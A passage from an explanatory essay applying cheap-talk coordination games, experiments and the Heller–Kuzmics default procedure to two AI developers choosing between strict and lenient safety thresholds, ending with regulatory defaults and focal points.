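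| Rounds of talk | Chance of naming one's own standard in the opening round | Chance of a final mismatch | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.520 | 0.240 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.298 | 0.351 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.216 | 0.392 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.201 | 0.400 |
| no limit | approaches 1 | approaches 0.200 | approaches 0.400 |

Each extra round gives developers another chance to agree, but it also reduces what they lose by holding out in earlier rounds. Once a developer can expect almost 0.4 after failing to agree, it has almost nothing to gain by accepting 0.4 now. The average payoff therefore never rises above 0.4. A matched pair shares a total of 1, so an average of 0.4 each means that they match only 80 per cent of the time.

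Even with unlimited talk, the probability that the developers choose different standards equals the difference between the two values, here 0.6 − 0.4, or 20 per cent. If each developer valued its own standard at 0.8 and the other at 0.2, they would still be mismatched 60 per cent of the time. Farrell therefore concludes that talk cannot achieve complete coordination if there is even a small conflict of interest.

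Farrell's conclusion depends on the two players using the same plan. Ganguly and Ray (2023), in *Information revelation and coordination using cheap talk*, describe how messages can serve as a coin toss. A and B agree beforehand to adopt S if their messages are the same and L if they differ, and each then sends one of two meaningless messages at random. Neither can shift the odds as long as the other picks at random. They always adopt the same standard and get 0.5 each on average, more than they would get from unlimited rounds of Farrell's talk. But someone has to establish this rule first, and Farrell's players start without it.

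Park (2002), in *Cheap-Talk Coordination of Entry by Privately Informed Firms*, is more optimistic about talk in a related setting. Privately informed firms deciding whether to enter a market can use cheap talk to reach an efficient outcome in every case.

### What it costs to make intensity credible

Developers exaggerate under the planner's rule because exaggerating has no downside for them. Ganguly and Ray study a game in which exaggerating can leave a player worse off, and players in that game can be honest about how strongly they prefer an outcome.

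In the game, both players know which outcome each prefers. Each player gets 1 from its favourite outcome, 0 from a mismatch, and an amount only it knows from the other player's favourite. Suppose that amount is 0.9 for a flexible player, who loses little by giving way, or 0.65 for a reluctant one. The players simultaneously announce whether they are flexible or reluctant. If one says flexible and the other reluctant, the flexible player gives way. If they say the same thing, nothing distinguishes them, so each chooses at random whether to insist or give way. Two reluctant players then mismatch about 52 per cent of the time, and two flexible ones about 50 per cent.

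The risk of a mismatch is barely enough to keep flexible players honest. If 40 per cent of players are flexible, a flexible player who admits it expects a payoff of 0.729. One who claims to be reluctant gets its preferred standard against other flexible players but risks a mismatch against reluctant ones, and expects 0.727.

With these values, Ganguly and Ray's condition implies that flexible and reluctant players are both honest only if the flexible share is between about 33 and 40 per cent. If only a tenth of players were flexible, reluctant players would pretend to be flexible to avoid mismatching with each other. If half were flexible, a flexible player would get a payoff of 0.773 from lying and 0.687 from honesty. Above the 33 to 40 per cent range, there can be equilibria in which flexible players admit they are flexible only some of the time.

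Ganguly and Ray also find that honest messages cannot usefully guide behaviour if only one player speaks or if the players speak in turn. With a single speaker, this is because a flexible speaker could claim to be reluctant and, if believed, get 1 instead of 0.9, with no risk of a clash with a similar claim.

Honesty lowers players' payoffs even when it is possible. With 40 per cent flexible players, each player averages 0.67 in the honest equilibrium, compared with 0.875 if they ignored types and tossed a coin between the two favourites.

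*Pre-Communication in a Coordination Game with Incomplete Information* (Li, Yang and Zhang, 2016) finds a similar pattern when intensity can take many values. Players can reveal roughly how much they care by choosing from a ranked set of messages. The messages become vaguer towards the top of the ranking, and some mismatches remain.

A neutral mediator can reduce this loss. Each player privately tells the mediator whether they are flexible or reluctant, and the mediator then tells each what to choose. If one is flexible and the other reluctant, the mediator picks the reluctant player's favourite. If both are flexible, it tosses a coin between their favourites. If both are reluctant, it also tosses a coin, but deliberately lets them mismatch 9 per cent of the time. With the numbers above, this is just enough to make flexible players report honestly, and the average payoff is about 0.878. The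 players follow the advice without enforcement because each expects the other to follow it.

Banks and Calvert (1992), in *A Battle-of-the-Sexes Game with Incomplete Information*, work out in general when the best achievable result requires a mediator. They point out that the players' goals of avoiding a mismatch and favouring whoever has more at stake conflict. Direct talk does not always allow the best trade-off between them. In the example here, a mediator does only slightly better than the coin toss (0.878 against 0.875), so a mediator is worth having only if the players' stakes differ greatly or it serves some other purpose.

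Players may benefit from talking even if they are not fully honest. Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström showed this in 2004 for two countries that each decide whether to arm without knowing the other's preferences. According to Ganguly and Ray's summary, an arms race that would be certain without talk can become very unlikely if the countries exchange messages first, although no equilibrium fully reveals their preferences. A country may arm mainly because it fears that its rival will, so a message that reduces this fear can change the outcome even if some doubt remains.

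### What people do when they can talk

Cooper and colleagues ran an early test of talk between people with opposed preferences, which they reported in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (1989). Participants knew each other's payoffs, and could announce which action they planned to take. Crawford gives the share of pairs that matched:

| Messages | Pairs that matched |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
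| Both players, one round | 55% |
| Both players, three rounds | 63% |
| One player only | 95% |

More rounds of messages helped but left many pairs mismatched, much as Farrell's model predicts. When only one player sent a message, the pair nearly always coordinated, and nearly always on the sender's preferred outcome. In the stag hunt, by contrast, the same researchers got better results when both players sent messages. Crawford's explanation is that stag hunters want the same outcome and need reassurance from each other, while players with opposed preferences need a way to decide who yields.

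Neither experiment involved private preferences. In *The effects of pre-play communication in a coordination game with incomplete information*, Hu, Kagel and colleagues (2020) had participants play a battle of the sexes, with and without messages beforehand, in which each player knew only the strength of their own preference. Messages made matching significantly more likely and raised payoffs. When two players sent different messages, they generally settled on the favourite of whoever claimed to care more. The messages also became more informative when a mismatch cost more, as we would expect if the risk of a mismatch deters exaggeration.

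In *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (2025), Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues tested Ganguly and Ray's game with the same values of 0.65 and 0.9 and a 40 per cent chance of being flexible. They recruited 144 students at the University of York and assigned 48 to each of three groups: no messages, messages from both players, or messages from one player chosen at random. Participants played 20 rounds, each with a new random partner and a newly drawn value. The only possible messages were "0.65" and "0.90". Each point was worth £1.

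Players told the truth in 78 per cent of reports when both reported and 81 per cent when only one did. Flexible players were almost as honest as reluctant ones. When both players reported, Cabrales and colleagues found behaviour close to the honest equilibrium, at least among pairs in which both told the truth. Among these pairs, when one player was flexible and the other reluctant, 77 per cent settled on the reluctant player's favourite. When both had the same value, 48 per cent mismatched, compared with the theoretical prediction of 50 to 52 per cent.

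Matching was most common when only one player could speak:

| Messages | Pairs that matched | Predicted matches | Predicted average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 48% | 0.456 |
| Both players | 63% | 73% | 0.67 |
| One player, if always honest | 69% | 100% | 0.905 |

Payoffs followed the same order, but the advantage of one speaker over two was modest. It was significant only at the 10 per cent level over all 20 rounds, and at the 5 per cent level in the last ten.

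When only one player could speak, 79 per cent of flexible speakers admitted that they were flexible, and 87 per cent of those then chose their partner's favourite. This departs from the standard prediction that selfish speakers would exaggerate and listeners would ignore them. If everyone behaved as most of these speakers did, one message would be enough to match the planner's result. Flexible speakers would give way and reluctant ones would not, so the pair would never settle on the favourite of the player with less at stake. A second message adds only the possibility that both players make the same claim and have no way to choose between them.

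Cabrales and colleagues suggest that people dislike lying. Even if the listener always believed them, flexible speakers would gain only 0.1 points, or 10p, by claiming to be reluctant, so a mild dislike of lying would be enough to deter them. If that is the explanation, the result may not carry over to developers, which could gain far more than 10p by overstating how much a threshold matters to them.

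But their figures are also consistent with speakers being honest because it earned them more. Listeners gave way to 72 per cent of speakers who claimed 0.65, and accepted the offer from 88 per cent of those who reported 0.90. On these averages, a flexible speaker who lied and then insisted would have earned about 0.72 a round, while one who told the truth and gave way would have earned about 0.79. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) similarly found that in other communication games, most truthful behaviour was a best response to people's beliefs about their opponents, and concern for others played a minimal role.

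This explanation leaves the listeners' behaviour unexplained. Speakers who claimed 0.65 then chose their own favourite 87 per cent of the time, so a reluctant listener could expect about 0.57 from giving way and 0.13 from holding out. Yet a third of reluctant listeners held out. They may have suspected a lie or resented having to give way, but in either case their resistance made exaggeration less profitable for speakers.

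Participants in all three groups earned less on average than they would have by always choosing player 1's favourite, which requires no messages. This rule would have paid 1 to player 1 and an average of 0.75 to player 2, or 0.875 per person. Participants averaged about 0.47 without messages and 0.56 when both players spoke. When one player spoke, the average was at most 0.66, a figure that assumes every matched pair earned the highest possible total. But participants kept the same role for all 20 rounds, so under that rule the same people would have had to give way every time.

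## Agreeing where preferences match and using a default where they differ

In Cabrales and colleagues' experiment, the two players always wanted different outcomes, whereas A and B may want the same one. If types are evenly spread, half of all pairs do. A and B can use announcements to find out whether they agree, and follow a default rule if they don't. Heller and Kuzmics prove that every equilibrium that further talk could not improve works this way.

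### The procedure

1. Each developer announces S or L.
2. If the announcements match, both adopt that standard.
3. If they differ, both adopt a default that they knew beforehand. The default can be S, L or the result of a coin toss.

Heller and Kuzmics (2019), in *Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, an earlier version of the same work, called the default a "fallback norm".

In the running example, A's type is 0.8 and B's is 0.4, so A announces S and B announces L. If the default is S, A gets 0.8 and B gets 0.4. If the default is L, A gets 0.2 and B gets 0.6. If a fair coin picks the standard, each gets 0.5 on average. Under either standard, neither developer gains by switching alone, because each gets 0 if their standards differ.

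When types are evenly spread, half of all pairs agree, and each developer in those pairs gets 3/4 on average. In the other half, one developer gets its favourite standard, worth 3/4 on average, and the other gets the standard it likes less, worth 1/4 on average. Developers in these pairs therefore average 1/2, whichever standard the pair adopts. The average over all pairs is 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/8 per developer.

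This is 1/8 more than a fixed rule achieves, and well above the 0.51 that A and B could expect when they announced their preferences without a default and still had to guess who would give way.

The average is 5/8 under any default, but individual types care a great deal about which one they have:

| Type | S as default | L as default | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
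| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

With S as the default, a developer of type 0.8 always ends up with S. Type 0.2 gets L, worth 0.8, if its partner also prefers L, and otherwise gets S, worth 0.2. Each case happens half the time, so type 0.2 averages 0.5. Type 0.4 gets 0.6 or 0.4 in the same two cases, so it also averages 0.5. Changing the default from S to L moves value from developers that prefer S to developers that prefer L, but doesn't change the total if types are evenly spread.

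### A coin that neither developer can bias

A coin toss treats the two standards alike, but if A tosses the coin in private, B has no reason to believe the result. Ganguly and Ray's matching-messages device solves this problem, and A and B can build it into their announcements.

Each developer adds a random bit, 0 or 1, to the standard it names, so the four possible messages are S0, S1, L0 and L1. If both name the same standard, they adopt it and ignore the bits. If they name different standards, they adopt S when the bits are equal and L when they are not. For example, S0 and L0 lead to S, while S0 and L1 lead to L.

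If either developer picks its bit at random, the two bits match half the time, whichever bit the other sends. Each developer can therefore guarantee a fair toss by randomising its own bit, even if the other tries to cheat.

The bits must arrive at the same time. If A saw B's bit first, A could copy it and get S in every disagreement. Sealing the bits in two envelopes and opening them together would prevent this.

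The same method can produce other odds. Each developer could send a digit from 0 to 9, and they could keep the last digit of the sum. If they adopt S when the result is below 7, S has a 70 per cent chance. Again, neither developer can change these odds as long as the other picks its digit at random.

### Honesty without knowing what others prefer

Let d be the chance that the developers adopt S after a disagreement. It is 1 if the default is S, 0 if the default is L and 1/2 with a fair coin. The chance that they adopt S is then:

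| | Partner announces S | Partner announces L |
|---|---|---|
| **Announce S** | 1 | d |
| **Announce L** | d | 0 |

Announcing S rather than L raises the chance of S from d to 1 if the partner announces S, and from 0 to d if the partner announces L. Neither change can be negative, so a developer that prefers S never does better by announcing L, and the reverse holds for a developer that prefers L. This is true even if one developer hears the other's announced preference before announcing its own, so only the random bits need to be simultaneous.

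Without a default, the risk of a mismatch gave A, with type 0.6, a reason to say L when nine in ten developers preferred L. If a fair coin settles disagreements, A expects 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51 from saying S and 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.41 from saying L. A no longer has a reason to say L because disagreeing no longer risks a mismatch.

A and B don't need to agree on how common each preference is. If A thinks that nearly everyone prefers S and B thinks that nearly everyone prefers L, at least one of them will be wrong about how often it will get its favourite, but neither would change its announcement or its action. We can therefore drop the assumption that the odds of each type are common knowledge. Honesty about intensity was more fragile in Ganguly and Ray's game, because it depended on the share of flexible players and on everyone knowing that share.

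This independence covers only beliefs about preferences. A and B must still agree on what the default is. If A thinks it is S and B thinks it is L, every disagreement ends in a mismatch.

### What it means for an equilibrium to survive further talk

The procedure is one of many equilibria. Developers can ignore cheap talk, so every equilibrium of the base game without messages is still an equilibrium when A and B can send them. For example, A and B could exchange messages, ignore them and each adopt its own favourite standard, mismatching half the time.

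Heller and Kuzmics narrow the set of equilibria by asking what would happen if A and B could talk again after exchanging their messages but before acting. By then, each has learned something about the other. If only developers with types above one half announce S, B can rule out every type below one half once A announces S. The types still possible are A's *remaining types*. An equilibrium is *communication-proof* if no further round of talk could lead to another equilibrium that is at least as good for every remaining type of both developers and better for some.

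The condition requires a new plan to suit every remaining type so that accepting it reveals nothing about a developer. If the plan suited only the types that care little, a developer that accepted it would reveal that it cared little, and its partner might use this against it.

Heller and Kuzmics's theorem identifies the communication-proof equilibria by three properties. An equilibrium is communication-proof if it has all three, and only then:

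- The developers never mismatch.
- If both prefer the same standard, they adopt it.
- Messages convey direction but not intensity. Two developers that prefer S face the same odds of getting it, even if one of them cares much more.

### Why nothing can improve on the procedure

In any equilibrium with these properties, each message must reveal which standard its sender prefers. Suppose instead that some developers that prefer S and some that prefer L send the same message, say "hello". Two of these developers that both prefer S must end up with S, and two that both prefer L must end up with L. Each sees only "hello" from the other, so each must choose the standard it prefers. A developer that prefers S would then mismatch with one that prefers L, which contradicts the first property.

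Suppose the two developers have sent their messages and tossed any coin the plan calls for, and are about to adopt S. At least one of them must prefer S, since otherwise they would be adopting L. That developer is already certain to get the best outcome it can. A new plan that leaves it no worse off must also lead to S for certain, which gives the other developer no gain, so the two have no reason to renegotiate.

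The same is true if A and B reopen talks after a disagreement but before tossing the coin. Raising the chance of S hurts the developer that prefers L, and lowering it hurts the one that prefers S.

### Why other equilibria give way to it

The proof of the converse starts with an equilibrium that lacks one of the properties and shows that another round of talk would improve it.

Start with a mismatch. Suppose that, after some exchange of messages, A will adopt L with probability q and B will adopt L with probability p, and that they might mismatch. As in the base game, A adopts L if its type is below p, and B adopts L if its type is below q. A developer of type u on A's side expects the larger of u(1 − p) and (1 − u)p. In each of three cases, a further round of announcements with the right default is at least as good for everyone:

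| What the developers are likely to do | Default that improves on it |
|---|---|
| Each is at least as likely to adopt S as L | S |
| Each is at least as likely to adopt L as S | L |
| One probably adopts S and the other probably adopts L | Fair coin |

In the S case, a developer that prefers S now gets it for certain. A developer that prefers L used to get L only if both it and its partner chose L. Since p and q are at most 1/2, every partner that would have chosen L has a type below 1/2, so it prefers L and will now announce L. The developer therefore still gets L with all of those partners, and it now gets at least S where it once risked a mismatch. The L case is the same with the standards swapped.

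In the running example, if each developer silently follows its own preference, types 0.8 and 0.2 both get 0.40. If they switch to announcements with S as the default, type 0.8 gets 0.80 and type 0.2 gets 0.50. Type 0.2 would prefer L as the default, but it still prefers this plan to silently following preferences.

The coin is for pairs that are likely to adopt different standards. Suppose A will probably adopt L and B will probably adopt S. Most of A's remaining types must then prefer L strongly, and most of B's must prefer S strongly. With a coin, a developer gets its favourite standard whenever its partner shares its preference and has an even chance of getting it otherwise, so it always averages at least 1/2. A few of A's types may prefer S and have been relying on B to choose it. They also lose nothing, because the types of B that would have chosen S prefer it and will announce it.

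In each case, the procedure itself replaces the mismatch, and further talk cannot improve the procedure. The answer is therefore the same if someone objects that a new agreement should count only if it would itself last.

Next, suppose that the developers never mismatch but sometimes adopt S when both prefer L. To be sure of matching, both must plan to adopt S after those messages, whichever standard they prefer. They can then agree to keep S unless both announce L in a further round. Developers that prefer S still always get it, and those that prefer L sometimes get L instead of S. A fixed rule can be improved in the same way once developers can talk. If the rule is S, letting the quarter of pairs in which both prefer L opt out raises the average payoff from 1/2 to 5/8.

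The third property follows from the absence of mismatches. If A and B always match, a message can only change its sender's chance of getting S rather than L. Every developer that prefers S therefore chooses whichever message gives the highest chance of S, whether its type is 0.55 or 0.95. If a message helped developers with an intense preference, those with a mild preference for the same standard would send it too, which is the same kind of exaggeration that defeated the planner's rule.

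### One number is enough

Developers that prefer the same standard always adopt it, so communication-proof equilibria can differ only in what happens when developers disagree. How strongly a developer prefers a standard doesn't affect the odds, so every developer that prefers S has the same chance d of getting it in a disagreement. Once we know d and the share of developers that prefer each standard, we can work out what every type gets.

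Two communication-proof equilibria with the same d give every type the same expected payoff, even if the developers send one of two words in the first and exchange long technical memoranda in the second. That is why Heller and Kuzmics could describe the procedure in 2019 as "essentially the unique renegotiation-proof strategy".

The single number depends on treating A and B alike. If they can tell each other apart, for example because A is the larger company, "A's favourite" can also serve as the default. The chance of S in a disagreement is then 1 if A prefers S and 0 if B does. The developers never mismatch, and further talk cannot improve the outcome because A always gets the most it can. With evenly spread types, A averages 3/4 and B averages 1/2, so the average per developer is again 5/8.

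### Better for every type, or better on average?

The planner from the first section, who sees both types, achieves 2/3 by considering how strong each preference is. If A's type is 0.6 and B's is 0.1, the planner chooses L, for a total of 1.3. The procedure with S as the default chooses S, for a total of 0.7. Another procedure might capture part of this difference.

Heller and Kuzmics show that their equilibria are *interim Pareto efficient*, meaning that once developers know their own types but not their partners', no other scheme could make one type better off without making another worse off. To be no worse off under another scheme, each developer that prefers S needs at least a chance d of getting S in disagreements, and each that prefers L needs at least a chance 1 − d of getting L. These chances already add up to 1, so one type's chance can't rise without another's falling.

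This applies even to the planner's rule. It gives type 0.8 an average of 0.68, compared with 0.65 under a fair coin, but gives type 0.6 only 0.52, compared with 0.55. Every type between 1/4 and 3/4 would prefer the coin, except type 1/2, which is indifferent. Only developers with stronger preferences, below 1/4 or above 3/4, gain from the planner's rule.

A developer that did not yet know its type might accept that trade, because it might turn out to have a strong preference. The procedure is not always the best equilibrium when judged before developers know their types. Heller and Kuzmics give an example with four types in which an equilibrium with some mismatches has an average payoff of about 0.627, against 0.60 for their procedure.

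Four equally likely types, 0.1, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.9, produce nearly the same figures and show where the gain comes from. Suppose each developer announces a direction and whether its preference is strong or weak. They then proceed as follows:

| Announcements | What the developers do |
|---|---|
| Same direction | Adopt the standard that both prefer |
| Different directions, one strong and one weak | Adopt the strong developer's favourite |
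| Different directions, both weak | Toss a fair coin between S and L |
| Different directions, both strong | Toss a coin to decide whether to settle the matter with a second toss or let each choose alone |

When two strong developers choose separately, each insists on its favourite with probability 0.9. Neither can do better by changing strategy, since insisting yields an expected payoff of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and giving way yields 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. They mismatch 82 per cent of the time. Before the first toss, a strong developer in this position has an expected payoff of (0.5 + 0.09)/2 = 0.295.

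Weak types do slightly better by being honest. Type 0.51 expects a payoff of 0.5025 if it admits that its preference is weak. If it claims a strong preference, it wins against weak opponents but risks a mismatch against strong ones, and its expected payoff is 0.5001. The other possible lies are worse, so the plan is an equilibrium.

| Type | Fair coin as default | Strong and weak announcements |
|---|---|---|
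| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.700 | 0.749 |
| 0.51 or 0.49 | 0.505 | 0.5025 |
| Average | 0.6025 | 0.626 |

Only about 5 per cent of all pairs end up with different standards. Strong developers gain far more than weak developers lose, because a weak developer hardly minds which standard it gets and so loses almost nothing by accepting a strong developer's choice.

This arrangement would break down if the developers could keep talking. Suppose A and B have both claimed a strong preference and the outcome of the first coin toss means they must choose alone. Each now expects a payoff of 0.09, but would expect 0.5 if they tossed another coin instead. Every remaining type would accept, so they toss it. But if developers expect this second toss, a weak type that claims to be strong no longer risks a mismatch. Type 0.51 would then get 0.5075 from claiming to be strong and 0.5025 from being honest. All the weak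 types would exaggerate, so claims of strength would convey no information, and the developers would be back to announcing a direction and tossing a coin.

Developers can therefore get the higher average only if they can stop talking at the right moment. They might prefer to bind themselves to act on the first exchange of messages if they could, but two companies that meet regularly would find that hard to promise.

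### Could they punish whoever reopens the talks?

The definition of communication-proofness assumes that developers will move to a better arrangement when one is available. But an equilibrium can also specify what happens to a developer that proposes one. A and B might treat any such proposal as a sign of weakness and adopt the other side's favourite standard. In the four-type example, a strong developer that suggested skipping the first toss would then get 0.1 rather than 0.295. It would therefore not suggest this, and the mismatches would continue.

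The threat fails when it matters most, which is when the toss requires two strong developers to choose alone. Each then expects only 0.09, while being made to accept the other's favourite is worth 0.1, so making a proposal and being punished is slightly better than saying nothing. A harsher punishment would have to make a mismatch more likely, which would also hurt the developer carrying it out, so both would have a reason to call that off too. A third party could also get around the threat by putting the proposal to both developers at once, so that neither was the one who made it.

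Punishment does work if it comes early enough, though. A more basic difficulty is that ignoring a new message is always consistent with equilibrium. If B pays no attention to what A says, A has no reason to choose its words carefully, and B then has no reason to listen. Rationality alone doesn't force A and B to use another chance to talk, so communication-proofness is an extra assumption about how people behave when they share a language and can see that they are about to hurt each other.

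The laboratory evidence only partly supports this assumption. When Cooper and colleagues ran a battle of the sexes game, 37 per cent of pairs still mismatched after three rounds of messages. The participants had no default and no agreed way to toss a coin, so the experiment shows that people may fail to find the procedure, not that they would abandon it once they had it.

### When a mismatch is not the worst result

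The argument against mismatches depends on both developers getting less from a mismatch than from either shared standard. This condition fails in Aumann's stag hunt, where a hare hunter gets more when the other player hunts stag than when both hunt hare.

Suppose A gets 0.8 if both adopt S, 0.4 if both adopt L, 0.75 if it adopts L while B adopts S, and 0 if it alone adopts S. B gets 0.8 if both adopt L, 0.4 if both adopt S, 0.75 if it adopts S while A adopts L, and 0 if it alone adopts L. Each still prefers to match the other's choice when it knows that choice. But A now wants B to adopt S, and B wants A to adopt L, whatever each plans to do itself.

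In one equilibrium, each developer adopts the *other's* favourite with probability 8/9. If A adopts S, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 8/9, or about 0.71. If it adopts L, it gets 0.75 × 8/9 + 0.4 × 1/9, also about 0.71. The developers mismatch 80 per cent of the time, but each still gets more on average than the 0.6 that a fair coin would give.

No default could make both of them willing to stop. Matching would give them a total of 1.2 here, and they already have about 1.42, so at least one would lose. The step in the proof that replaces every mismatch with an announcement and a default therefore fails, and so does the conclusion that talk must lead to the procedure.

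Announcing a direction and following a default is still an equilibrium for these developers, but further talk is no longer assured to bring them to it. This is a concern for AI developers if a lenient developer benefits greatly when its rivals are strict. The theorem also excludes developers who prefer one standard so strongly that they would rather mismatch than adopt the other, because they would not follow an unfavourable default.

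### How the procedure could spread without anyone proposing it

Heller and Kuzmics also show that their equilibria are evolutionarily stable, which supports them even if no one calculates or reopens talks. The idea is that developers in a large population meet in pairs, try different ways of behaving and keep those that work.

Suppose everyone adopts S and ignores messages, and a few newcomers start to use a signal that nobody else uses. When a newcomer meets an established developer, it adopts S and gets 1/2 on average. When two newcomers meet, they recognise each other's signal and announce their preferences, with S as the default. They then average 5/8, and no type does worse than before. Evolutionary game theorists call such a signal a *secret handshake*. The newcomers' behaviour spreads because they lose nothing against others and gain among themselves.

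A population that already uses the procedure is much less vulnerable to a handshake. To attract every type, the handshake would have to give each of them at least as much as it gets now and some of them more, which the efficiency result rules out. In the four-type population, a group that began to distinguish strong from weak preferences would do well on average, but types 0.49 and 0.51 would lose slightly and return to the procedure. The strong types left in the group would then mainly risk mismatches with each other.

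Announcements also remove an instability. Without them, the rule that everyone adopts S could break down when 80 per cent of types lay below 0.25 or above 0.75.

Now suppose the same population can announce preferences, with S as the default when they differ. If developers that prefer S mistakenly adopt L in 5 per cent of disagreements, partners with types below 0.05 switch to L. These partners make up 16 per cent of the developers that prefer L, which would have been enough to set off further switches in the silent game. After a disagreement, however, the developers that prefer S all have types above 0.5, so each would adopt L only if it thought its partner was more likely than not to do so. Because 16 per cent is far below that threshold, they keep to S and the switching spreads no further.

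The average payoff in this population is about 0.66, compared with 0.41 in the only stable equilibrium without talk.

### Pedestrians and bidders

Most people have used a similar procedure when passing someone on a pavement. Each pedestrian may prefer one side, for example because they are about to enter a shop there. A glance or a slight lean shows which side each prefers, but not how strongly. If their preferences are compatible, they pass accordingly, and if not, they follow a local custom such as keeping right.

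Heller and Kuzmics's other motivating case is collusion in a spectrum auction, where a government sells licences to use radio frequencies. Suppose two telephone companies are bidding for an eastern and a western licence of similar value. If both bid for the same one, they push up the price and lose most of their profit, but if they take one each, both pay little. There are two ways to divide the licences, and each company privately knows which it prefers and by how much.

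This is the same game, where dividing the licences one way is S, dividing them the other way is L, and a bidding war is the mismatch. The companies may not be allowed to talk, but they can signal through their bids. In US spectrum auctions in the 1990s, some bidders put the number of a licence into the last digits of a bid to warn a rival away from it. If the signals show that the companies want different licences, each takes its favourite. If both want the eastern one, they need a default, such as giving it to whichever company already operates nearby.

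The theorem applies to these companies as it does to the pedestrians. They avoid every bidding war without needing to know how many rivals favour the east, and no other arrangement would be better for every type of bidder. The government receives less money, but the payoff table doesn't include this loss.

The efficiency results for A and B have the same limit, because they account only for the two developers' preferences. When both prefer the lenient threshold, L, the procedure always selects it, even if the default is the strict threshold, S. A fixed S rule would leave both worse off but might benefit everyone else.

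## Whether an outside rule can replace agreement

A and B's procedure works only if both know the default before they talk. Negotiating over the default themselves would reopen the disagreement it is meant to settle, because a developer of type 0.8 expects 0.80 with S as the default and only 0.50 with L. The default therefore usually has to come from a regulator, a standards body or long custom. An outsider with the power to set the default could also impose a fixed rule.

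### What a fixed rule costs

A fixed S rule and an S default lead to different results only when both developers prefer L. With evenly spread types, those pairs account for the difference between the 1/2 from a fixed rule and the 5/8 from talk with a default.

More generally, suppose a share l of developers prefers L and their average type is m. Both developers then prefer L in a share l² of pairs, and in those pairs each gains 1 − 2m on average from having it. The default therefore gains l² × (1 − 2m). Because l is squared, the gain shrinks quickly as l falls. If only one developer in ten preferred L, with an average type of 1/4, the gain would be 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Where nearly everyone prefers the same standard, developers lose almost nothing under a fixed rule and don't have to announce anything.

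But a fixed rule needs an enforcer in exactly the cases where it differs from a default. If the rule is S and two developers with types 0.3 and 0.2 tell each other their types, both will want to switch to L. Without enforcement, a fixed rule therefore becomes a default as soon as the developers can talk.

Whether enforcement is worth having depends on people outside the game. Suppose that every pair that adopts L causes harm of e to others, measured in the same units as the developers' payoffs. With evenly spread types, the totals per pair are:

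| Rule | Pairs that adopt L | Developers' total | Total after harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| L default | 3/4 | 1.25 | 1.25 − 0.75e |
| S default | 1/4 | 1.25 | 1.25 − 0.25e |
| Fixed S | none | 1 | 1 |

The two defaults do equally well if the harm, e, is zero, and any harm above zero makes S the better default. A fixed S rule beats the S default only if e is above 1, the average combined gain to two developers who both prefer L from getting L instead of S. A regulator who thinks the harm is above zero but below 1 should therefore prefer a strict default to a strict mandate, even before counting the cost of enforcement.

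### Which default is better on average

When types are evenly spread, the developers themselves do equally well on average under either default. Under other distributions, one default is better for them, and the following calculation from the model shows which. It again assumes that the two types are independent.

1. The default matters only when one developer prefers S and the other prefers L.
2. Let a be the average type of developers that prefer S, and b the average type of those that prefer L. When two such developers meet, adopting S yields a + b in total on average.
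3. Adopting L yields (1 − a) + (1 − b), or 2 − (a + b).
4. S is therefore the better default exactly when a + b is above 1.

This is the same as asking which side cares more. The sum is above 1 if developers that prefer S are further from one half, on average, than developers that prefer L.

The number of developers on each side affects how often disagreements happen. But each disagreement is between one developer from each side, so a majority carries no extra weight once a disagreement has arisen.

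A minority's standard can therefore be the better default. Suppose nine developers in ten have type 0.4, a mild preference for L, and one in ten has type 0.9, a strong preference for S. The sum is 1.3, so the default should be S:

| Rule | Type 0.9 gets | Type 0.4 gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed S | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.450 |
| Fixed L | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.550 |
| L default | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.558 |
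| S default | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.612 |

Here the best fixed rule is L, but the best default is S. A fixed rule applies the same standard to everyone, so the large majority's mild preference for L outweighs the minority's strong preference for S. Under an S default, the majority still gets L whenever two of its members meet, which is most of the time. If the default changes from L to S, each majority member loses 0.02 on average, and each minority member gains 0.72.

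A coin toss would give an average payoff of 0.585, halfway between the two defaults. Heller and Kuzmics show that, in general, no equilibrium without mismatches has a higher average payoff than the better of the two plain defaults. If developers could settle the default before they knew their own types, they would all want the better one.

The hard part for a regulator is finding out how strongly developers prefer one standard to another. A public consultation that asks firms which standard they prefer will show only how many prefer each one. If it asks how strongly they feel, firms have the same reason to exaggerate as they had with each other. The regulator would need evidence that is hard to fake, such as audited figures for what each safeguard costs to run.

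In the example, choosing the wrong default does limited harm. An L default does worse than an S default by 0.054 on average, but it still does better than having every developer follow its own preference, which averages 0.495.

### Following a rule that nobody enforces

After a disagreement, a developer of type u will adopt S if it thinks the probability that its partner will too is above 1 − u. With S as the default, A (type 0.8) needs to be only a little more than 20 per cent sure that B will comply. B (type 0.4) needs to be more than 60 per cent sure of A, and a developer of type 0.05 would need to be more than 95 per cent sure of its partner. So an unenforced default works if it makes the developer that dislikes it confident enough that the other will comply.

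Thomas Schelling explained in 1960 how something non-binding can make people confident about what others will do. He asked residents of New Haven where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two had not arranged a time or place. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and almost everyone chose noon. Such an outcome is called a *focal point*. It stands out, so each person expects the others to choose it and does best by choosing it too.

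A third party can create a focal point too. Schelling's examples were a department store that puts up signs suggesting where separated shoppers should meet, and a bystander who directs traffic at a junction when the lights have failed. The second case is closer to A and B's. Each driver would like to go first, but a driver who is signalled to stop has good reason to expect the other to go, and would rather wait than crash.

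In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, McAdams (2000) argued that law often works like the bystander. People usually explain obedience to law by its penalties or by a belief that it is legitimate. McAdams added that people also obey because a legal rule lets them predict what others will do. Most drivers would follow a rule to drive on the left even if the police never stopped anyone.

Other bodies can also suggest an outcome, but McAdams thought law had some advantages. Governments publicise it more widely, its legitimacy makes it stand out from competing suggestions, and legal officials may have a record of correctly predicting which outcome people will settle on. By this reasoning, a default from a little-known standards body might fail even if the same wording would work in a statute.

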